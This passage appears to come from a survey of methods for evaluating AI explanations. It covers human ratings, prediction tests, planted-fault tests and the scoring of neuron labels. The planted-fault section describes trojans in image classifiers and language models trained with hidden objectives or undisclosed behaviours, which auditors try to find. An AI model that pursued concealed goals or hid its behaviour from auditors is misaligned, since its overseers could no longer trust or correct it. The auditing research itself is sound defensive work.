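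With about ten students per version, the percentages are rough, but a gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be chance. The students applied the standard they had set themselves, but explanations 1 and 3 left out the fact that the model violated it. Scoring the explanations by trust would put explanation 3 first and explanation 2, the only one that showed the model's use of race and gender, last. Six other students could query the model interactively, for instance to see how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

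### Preference and performance on the same task

Buçinca and colleagues also measured how well people did with each kind of explanation. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and an AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal. Example-based explanations showed four meals that the AI treated as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants who saw explanations got one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest. The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals, and the explanation could reveal the error. For one meal, the rule-based explanation included avocados and bacon, but the plate held apples and beets.

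In the first experiment, 183 people who knew the meals' true fat content predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, people made their own judgements about the meals. Of these people, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| Task | Measure | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Preferred | 62% | 38% |
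| | Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding with the AI | Preferred | 37% | 63% |
| | Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. When they made real decisions, they preferred the explanations with which they missed more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

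They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Predicting an AI requires studying its explanations, and people who had to do this rated the examples as less demanding. Someone judging a meal can just accept the recommendation, and a list of ingredients may make the AI seem competent even if nobody checks it. The paper reports no ratings of effort for the second experiment, so this remains a guess.

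The gap between 63% and 48% rests on about three AI errors per person for each kind of explanation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they were right more often (74% against 68%). Choosing by trust would therefore have led to the right decision about whether to show explanations, but the wrong one about which kind better helps people catch errors.

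The experimenters simulated the AI, so there was no computation for the explanations to describe. Their study is evidence about whether ratings predict usefulness, but not about whether they predict faithfulness. Hase and Bansal found a similar mismatch between people's ratings of explanations and how well the explanations helped them predict a real model's behavior.

### Explanations written by language models

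A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute this to training. Models learn first from human-written text and then from human feedback, which rewards responses that seem coherent to a rater. People's ratings of these explanations therefore measure something close to what the training already optimised.

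In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and generates an explanation that cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction was actually based on the weekday of the appointment. The doctor accepts the prediction because the stated reasons are medically sensible. The doctor needed an accurate explanation, but it would have looked absurd and received a low rating. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend taking account of raters' expertise, because a lay person may be impressed by technical terms where a doctor would notice flawed reasoning. This would improve judgements of the medical reasoning, but it would not help here because the doctor cannot tell whether the blood count affected the prediction.

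Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text that accompany a model's answers. The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. The questions came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were too hard for most of the participants, who were high-school graduates. Half of the answers were wrong. After each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer:

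| Explanation | Written by | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5% |

The text that people found most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer came from a different model, which had no part in producing that answer. R1's own trace may not be faithful either, but R1 did generate it while producing the answer.

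Palod and colleagues also conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increase false trust, but their evidence for this is weaker. People accepted 54% of wrong answers with no explanation, 54% with the trace and 58% with the one-sided explanation. Each group of 25 people judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of four points could easily be chance. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%.

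*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's doctoral thesis (2026), treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility (whether an explanation helps people reach their goal) as separate qualities. It includes a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). An AI judged eight claims true or false, and for each claim 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty. All three groups could open the documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

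Both groups with real explanations rated them more helpful than the third group rated its sentence. But the explanations had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the AI or how often they followed it, whether it was right or wrong. Ratings also did not distinguish the two kinds of explanation. The method for explaining uncertainty identifies passages that influence the model's certainty and then has the model describe them, while the verdict explanations came only from prompting the model to justify itself. The two kinds explained different things, so comparing their ratings is not a clean test of whether people rate faithful explanations higher.

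*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments with stronger effects on behaviour, in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the AI too much. Warren and colleagues suggest that their own participants avoided this because they had the evidence at hand. That kind of evidence may be harder to provide in studies with lasting consequences for users, such as those on medical advice.

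### What ratings are good for

People's ratings can show that an explanation is too hard to understand, which a test of faithfulness cannot. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without technical training. For example, a complete list of a network's weights describes its computation perfectly but would be useless to almost everyone.

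Some evidence suggests that people use explanations more when they rate them as more helpful. In the fact-checking study, the groups that found their explanations more helpful reported using them in about 60% of decisions, compared with 34% for the group that saw only the restated verdict. They were also less likely to open every document (about 56% did, compared with 83%). They evidently relied on the explanation instead of some of the evidence, which saves work if the explanation is right.

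For some purposes, a plausible explanation is enough. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!. The useful reply is $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$, even if the model had memorised the answer. Students' ratings are a reasonable way to judge such a reply, because it is meant to explain factorials rather than how the model got the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues extend this defence to serious decisions. They propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, such as the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis, and leaving the decision to the doctor. This seems to conflict with their statement that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two claims are compatible only where the reader can check the argument independently. A doctor can verify a test result without knowing what the model computed,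 but a judge cannot tell whether a model used race from how persuasive its argument is.

### Design choices that change the result

Even as a measure of plausibility, a rating depends on how the experimenter asks for it. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people headlines from language models with various justifications, some of them deliberately false. When people rated each response separately, their trust was high and did not differ significantly between types of justification. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false justifications lower. Separate ratings alone would have suggested that people don't notice false justifications. Most users see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are probably closer to ordinary use.

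Style can also influence people's preferences more than quality does. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose between two answers of different quality, and many preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. An experiment has to vary both style and quality to separate their effects, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did with the tone and correctness of a model's written reasoning.

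Asking participants to think aloud is a standard way to learn why they answer as they do, but it may change the answers. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their decision task with 11 people who voiced their thoughts. Eight preferred the example-based explanations. Participants in the prediction task had also preferred these, but those who made the same decisions in silence had not. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more closely. The sample could equally explain the difference, since it was tiny and consisted mainly of graduate students. A safer use of the method is to improve a study's design before the main experiment, as Warren and colleagues did. Their first participants read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a time limit and asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true.

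Order affects people's judgements because they learn and tire as they go. Buçinca and colleagues varied which kind of explanation came first and placed the AI's errors at the same positions for everyone. Their interviews suggest that fixing the errors' positions was wise, because an error damaged people's trust in later recommendations more when it seemed inconsistent with earlier errors.

The most informative control is a group that sees no explanation, and it plays the same part as a randomised network does for a probe. Without it, a score of 3.8 out of 5 looks like a success. These are average scores from two of the studies that included such a group:

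| Study | Rating | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Understanding of how the AI decided (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 3.26 | 3.78 |
| Warren and colleagues | Helpfulness of the explanation (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.80 and 3.88 |
| Warren and colleagues | Usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.98 and 5.12 |

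People who received an AI's recommendation about a meal without an explanation still tended to agree that they understood how the AI had made the recommendation. Explanations raised that score by only 0.17 points. In the fact-checking study, the sentence that repeated the verdict scored 4.70 out of 7 as an explanation.

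## Asking people to predict the model or find a planted fault

Unlike a rating, a prediction can be checked against a correct answer. An experimenter can ask people what a model will output, run the model, and count how often they were right. Forward simulation, in which people predict the output for a given input, works this way. So does a form of counterfactual simulation in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

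Suppose a heat map of the disappointed film review is darkest on "disappointing". Participants might have to predict the network's verdict after someone replaces that word with "surprising". The effect of the explanation is the difference it makes to their accuracy:

$$\Delta = P(\hat{y} = f(x) \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\hat{y} = f(x) \mid \text{without explanation}).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the participant's prediction and $f(x)$ is the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If 70% of predictions match the model's output with the heat map and 62% match without it, the effect is 8 percentage points.

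### Five methods tested on students

People can score well on a prediction test without learning anything about the model. The explanation may contain the answer. LIME, which approximates a model around one input by a weighted sum of a few words or facts, includes the model's predicted probability in its explanation, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test input can read off the output. People can also rely on their own knowledge of the task. If a film-review classifier is right 81% of the time, someone who judges every review correctly and ignores the explanations will predict 81% of its outputs.

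Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent both. They used two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the original 16 again with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's outputs for altered inputs, and the explanations were for the original ones. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so guessing the true label did not help.

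The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. The prototype method is itself a classifier, and it shows the known example it treats as most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction changes. The composite method combines LIME with these three.

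The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, grouped once by type of data and once by type of test:

| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
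| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results with an asterisk were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce one such result on average, even if no method worked. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could also have missed real improvements of about 5 points.

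Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the participants always worked without explanations first and with them second. Practice alone could have raised their scores, and no group repeated the test without explanations to measure this. The small improvements are therefore even weaker evidence that the explanations helped.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite and LIME explanations received some of the highest ratings, but the composite did not clearly improve people's predictions. Hase and Bansal checked whether people were more likely to predict correctly after an explanation they had rated highly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3.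 There was no detectable link between ratings and accuracy, though a modest one remains possible.

Two of the film reviews show what made an explanation useful. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version changed "sucks" to "bothers" and kept the funny moment. LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one, which suggested that the verdict would stay positive. It did, and five of six responses were right with LIME or prototype explanations, compared with three of six before. The other review praised a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events". The verdict became negative after edits that included replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", and only 7 of 13 responses were right. Anchor's rule was that the review contained "bittersweet". This was a sufficient condition for the original prediction,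 so it didn't show what the model would predict without that word.

### Predicting what activates a unit

People can also predict the activity of a single part of a network. In an image classifier, this part is often a channel, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. A common way to explain a channel is feature visualisation. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates the channel strongly. The resulting images are often striking, and researchers have used them extensively to describe what networks detect.

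Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic feature visualisations help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw reference images that activated the channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and close to the chance level of 50% with no reference images, so the visualisations conveyed something about the channel. But with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same channel, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experience with this kind of network made no significant difference.

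These figures are upper bounds by design, because the two photographs to choose between came from opposite extremes of the channel's activity, which made the choice as easy as possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how much this matters, using more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. When the choice was easy, people were right about 80% of the time with natural reference images, whichever network the unit came from. They did no better on networks with more parameters or more training data than on GoogLeNet, the old, small network in which researchers had developed feature visualisation.

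For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then drew the test photographs from less extreme points, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activity, and kept the reference images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. They found no separate peaks in the distribution of activity to suggest that a unit responds to one pattern at its highest activity and to another below it, which would have made the harder test unfair. It seems more likely that people had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs without learning how it behaves on the rest.

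Even if people predicted a unit's activity perfectly, researchers would still need to intervene on the unit to learn what it contributes to the network's output. Testing with people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $25,000 to test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units, which helps explain why researchers now have language models simulate neurons instead.

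### When heat maps help

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heat map on three problems where someone might want an explanation. In the first, a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network had learned to separate two families of leaves that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

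In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. The experimenters hid the heat maps during the test so that the maps could not reveal the answer. Each participant worked under only one condition, which avoids the practice effect. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually conspicuous regions that had nothing to do with the network. The second control was needed because people might pay closer attention to any image with something drawn on it.

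A method's score is people's accuracy after training with its maps divided by accuracy after training without maps, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
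| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Asterisks mark significant improvements over training without maps. In the last round of the husky test, people who trained with GradCAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's outputs, compared with 62.9% for those who trained without maps. No method, including GradCAM, helped people predict the outputs for the foxes.

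Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. A map that highlights the background is enough for people to predict a husky-or-wolf classifier that relies on snow. But when a map highlights a fox's ear, people still don't know which ear shape the classifier labels as a kit fox. Colin and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This correlation covers only three problems, which also differ in other ways, so it's suggestive at best.

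They also compared usefulness with a common automatic test of faithfulness, which deletes the most highlighted pixels and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Maps that did better on this test were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. Neither measure can therefore substitute for the other. This doesn't show that faithful maps are useless, because the deletion test's result depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing pixels.

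### Predicting from written explanations

A language model's explanation of its answer often states that answer, so people asked to predict the answer could just copy it. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead test people on related questions. They call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it lets people correctly predict the model's answers to these questions.

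In one of their examples, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Another language model writes follow-up questions. People then state which answer the explanation implies, and the experimenter drops any question for which it implies none. With invented follow-ups and answers, the result might be:

| Follow-up question | Implied by the explanation | Model's answer |
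|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes |
| Can gulls fly? | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | no |
| Can salmon fly? | nothing | dropped |

Let $C^*$ be the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer people infer for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share that match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}] = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5.$$

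Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are. It is 1 minus their average similarity, taken over all pairs. One measure of similarity is the number of words two questions share, divided by the number of different words in both, without common words such as "can". "Sparrows fly" and "penguins fly" share one word out of three, and so does every other pair, so

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67.$$

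Precision does not depend on whether the explanation is true. If the model answered that penguins and ostriches can fly, the explanation "all birds can fly" would have a precision of 1, even though it is false about birds. A sensible explanation can also mislead. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

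On yes-or-no factual questions, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. As a check, they made models justify the answer the models had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect bad explanations. The correlation between precision and people's plausibility ratings was only 0.012. Unreliable ratings can't fully explain this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388.

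Precision lacks a comparison with people who haven't seen the explanation. A reader who knows that GPT-4 is usually right could predict many of its answers without an explanation. Recent studies therefore return to comparing accuracy with and without an explanation, though most replace the people with language models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five language models predict how 18 models, including some of the five, would answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The test cases were real records that differed from the explained case in at most two facts. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

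Since a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, they also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

A rise from 75% to 81% is 24% of the possible improvement (0.06/0.25). Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Some explanations were badly wrong. In about 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors chose the wrong answer after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than steer it into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to steer into the men.

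Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. How much they helped depended on how the researchers built the questions and on who was predicting. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted more answers correctly without them.

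*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations' confident claims about what would change the answer were often false. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A benefit measured with one predictor on one set of questions is weak evidence of a benefit in other settings.

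### Helpful for the wrong reason

An explanation may improve predictions by giving information about the task instead of the model. Hong and Roth tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), using questions about short passages. A language model read another model's step-by-step reasoning about one question, then predicted that model's answer to a different question on the same passage. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised the share of exactly correct predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the share for two other models by an average of 18.2 points, although it described neither of them.

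Most of the benefit therefore came from facts about the passage that would help predict any competent model. In one of the paper's examples, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage does not mention such an office. This nearly gives the answer away, because a predictor can conclude without understanding Llama that it will decline to answer.

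Some of the benefit seems specific to the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, predictions improved less, even when the other model was stronger.

Presentation also affects the score. Hong and Roth used an automatic method to find the sentence that most influenced an answer. Inserting that sentence into a fixed template raised exact predictions by 10 to 17 points. When a language model turned the same evidence into one fluent sentence, the gain was about 2 points. The rewritten version may have lost details the predictor needed, and a reader could not have noticed the loss.

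Success on a prediction test may not carry over to another activity either. Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred different explanations when predicting what an AI would do than when making decisions with it.

Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee that people have learned the model's real reasons. One of Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of their bail model left out race and gender, which the model used. Someone who memorised the explanation's rules could still predict nearly every decision about defendants like those in the data. Only a test that changed race or gender alone would reveal the mistake, and a researcher would have to suspect the problem to write one.

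### Faults that the experimenter planted

When experimenters build a fault into a model, they know the right answer and can test whether an explanation leads people to it. Colin and colleagues ran a mild version of this test by deliberately training the husky classifier on biased images. Heat maps helped people predict its mistakes, but snow is easy to see and name, and participants did not have to state what was wrong with the classifier. Colin and colleagues also describe a study on synthetic data in which people had to identify the attributes that biased a model. None of the explanations in that study helped more than no explanation.

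For *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on an artificial signal, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They then tested heat maps, explanations based on concepts, and lists of influential training examples. These were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was blur, which has no location for a heat map to highlight. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on the signal when it did not. A planted-fault test therefore also needs models without the fault, because a method that reports the fault in every model would otherwise appear to succeed.

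In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues inserted 12 trojans into an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular output whenever a trigger appears. The triggers included pasted patches and changes in the style of the whole image. Sixteen heat-map methods often failed to pick out the trigger even in images that contained it, and an investigator who didn't know the trigger would rarely have such images. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that synthesise images from the network alone, and asked people to identify the trigger from those images.

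With language models, the planted fault can be a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, would score highly, even when they were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The unsuccessful team had no access to the model's weights or training data, so its failure does not show how much the sparse autoencoders helped the other teams.

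*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models for comparing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, and the experimenters count how often it identifies the behaviour. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent identify more behaviours, and the agent did best with tools that only examined the models' outputs. These results are for an AI investigator, and people might use the same evidence differently.

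Success on planted faults may overstate how well a method would find natural ones. An experimenter usually plants a single fault that someone can describe in a sentence, and checks that the model has it. A fault that arises in ordinary training may be weaker, or may consist of several behaviours that no single term covers. But if a method misses a strong, simple planted fault, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model.

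### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues include both prediction and fault-finding in a wider scheme for evaluating interpretability methods. They propose five dimensions and argue that a strong method should do well on all of them:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Correlation between the two across inputs |
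| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Share of inputs on which the identified components matter |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives irrelevant changes | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Ablating the components, or everything else |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it |

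For causal validity, let $M$ be the model's average performance on the behaviour, $M_{-S}$ its performance with components $S$ ablated, and $M_{S}$ its performance with everything except $S$ ablated. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{S}}{M}.$$

Necessity and sufficiency scores can differ completely. In Méloux and colleagues' small network, where either of two units can switch on the output, each unit has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A researcher who reported only one score would conclude that the unit is either irrelevant or the whole explanation, depending on which score they chose.

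The scheme includes four tasks for people. In the prediction task, they see an explanation and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. In the identification task, they look at a model's errors and name the cause, and the experimenter records their accuracy and the time they take. In the intervention task, they propose a repair and the experimenter tries it. The score is the chance of fixing the error with the explanation minus the chance without it. In the agreement task, several people interpret the same material, for example by summarising the passages that activate an SAE feature, and the experimenter measures how closely their interpretations agree.

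The first three tasks check people's answers against the model's output, the cause of an error or the result of a repair. Identification requires the experimenter to know the cause, which is easiest if they planted it. Agreement only compares people's answers with each other, so several people could look at the same passages and agree on the same wrong summary.

Barez and colleagues concede that other formulas could also be reasonable and that any threshold for success will be somewhat arbitrary. Covering all five dimensions may take too many resources for a large study, and the tasks for people are the main obstacle. The choice of people also matters, because an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

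## How labels for neurons and features are scored

A neuron is a single unit of the network, usually a hidden unit in the feed-forward part (MLP) of a transformer layer. A large language model has millions of neurons, and a large sparse autoencoder can have a million features. Nobody can study that many by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write each label from the passages on which the neuron or feature is most active. They then test the label on other passages.

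In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons of the older language model GPT-2 XL in this way. Each label is a guess from a small and unusual sample, so how far it can be trusted depends heavily on where the sample comes from and how demanding the test is.

### One neuron and three datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They took the final layer's activation at the marker that opens each sentence and treated each of its 768 numbers as a neuron. These are the sentences that activated neuron 221 most in three of the collections:

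| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions could have labelled neuron 221 "meanings of songs" with some confidence. The neuron was not unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

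The patterns were real. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They also both found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for random directions in activation space. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, because random directions produce such patterns about as often.

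This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to the next. Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, whose averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

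BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues took four collections of sentences, sorted each into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. By chance, about the same share of pairs would show such a trend in a single collection, but almost none would show it in all four.

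They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Using text from mixed sources also helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, which combines many sources, and the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its very strongest activations all occurred in one kind of text.

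### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose an SAE trained on the film classifier has a feature with the label "complaints about pacing". To test the label, a researcher takes three of the snippets that activate the feature most and three at random:

| Snippet | Activation | Simulated from the label | Active, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the second act drags" | 9 | 8 | yes |
| "painfully slow" | 8 | 9 | yes |
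| "sluggish from the start" | 7 | 7 | yes |
| "a superb cast" | 0 | 0 | no |
| "filmed in Iceland" | 0 | 0 | no |
| "the score won an award" | 0 | 0 | no |

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A language model reads the label and a text, without seeing the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. (The table simplifies this to one number per snippet.) The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

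$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}} = \frac{97}{98} \approx 0.99.$$

Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests in 2024 that take less. In detection, a language model serves as a judge and uses the label to identify which passages contain tokens that activate the feature. The judge in the table classifies all six passages correctly. In fuzzing, the researcher marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. With this label, the judge should accept marks around "drags" in the first passage and reject marks around "filmed" in the fifth. Researchers can report the results of either test as accuracy or AUROC.

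### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

The scores look excellent, but the snippets came from the two extremes of the feature's activity. Six more snippets give a different picture:

| Snippet | Activation | Simulated from the label | Active, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "felt twice its length" | 0 | 8 | yes |
| "I kept checking my watch" | 0 | 8 | yes |
| "a slow smile" | 3 | 0 | no |
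| "slow-cooked lamb" | 2 | 0 | no |
| "a slow leak in the roof" | 2 | 0 | no |
| "stuck in the slow lane" | 2 | 0 | no |

The feature apparently responds to words for slowness, most strongly when they criticise a film. It does not respond to complaints about pacing that lack such a word. Over all twelve snippets, the correlation falls to 0.54 and the judge is right only half the time.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, separate the two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of texts matching the label on which the neuron is active. Recall is the share of texts activating the neuron that match the label. In the example, five snippets match the label and three of those activate the feature, while seven activate it in all:

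$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.5.

Huang and colleagues applied these measures to 300 GPT-4 labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one into a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fit the label.

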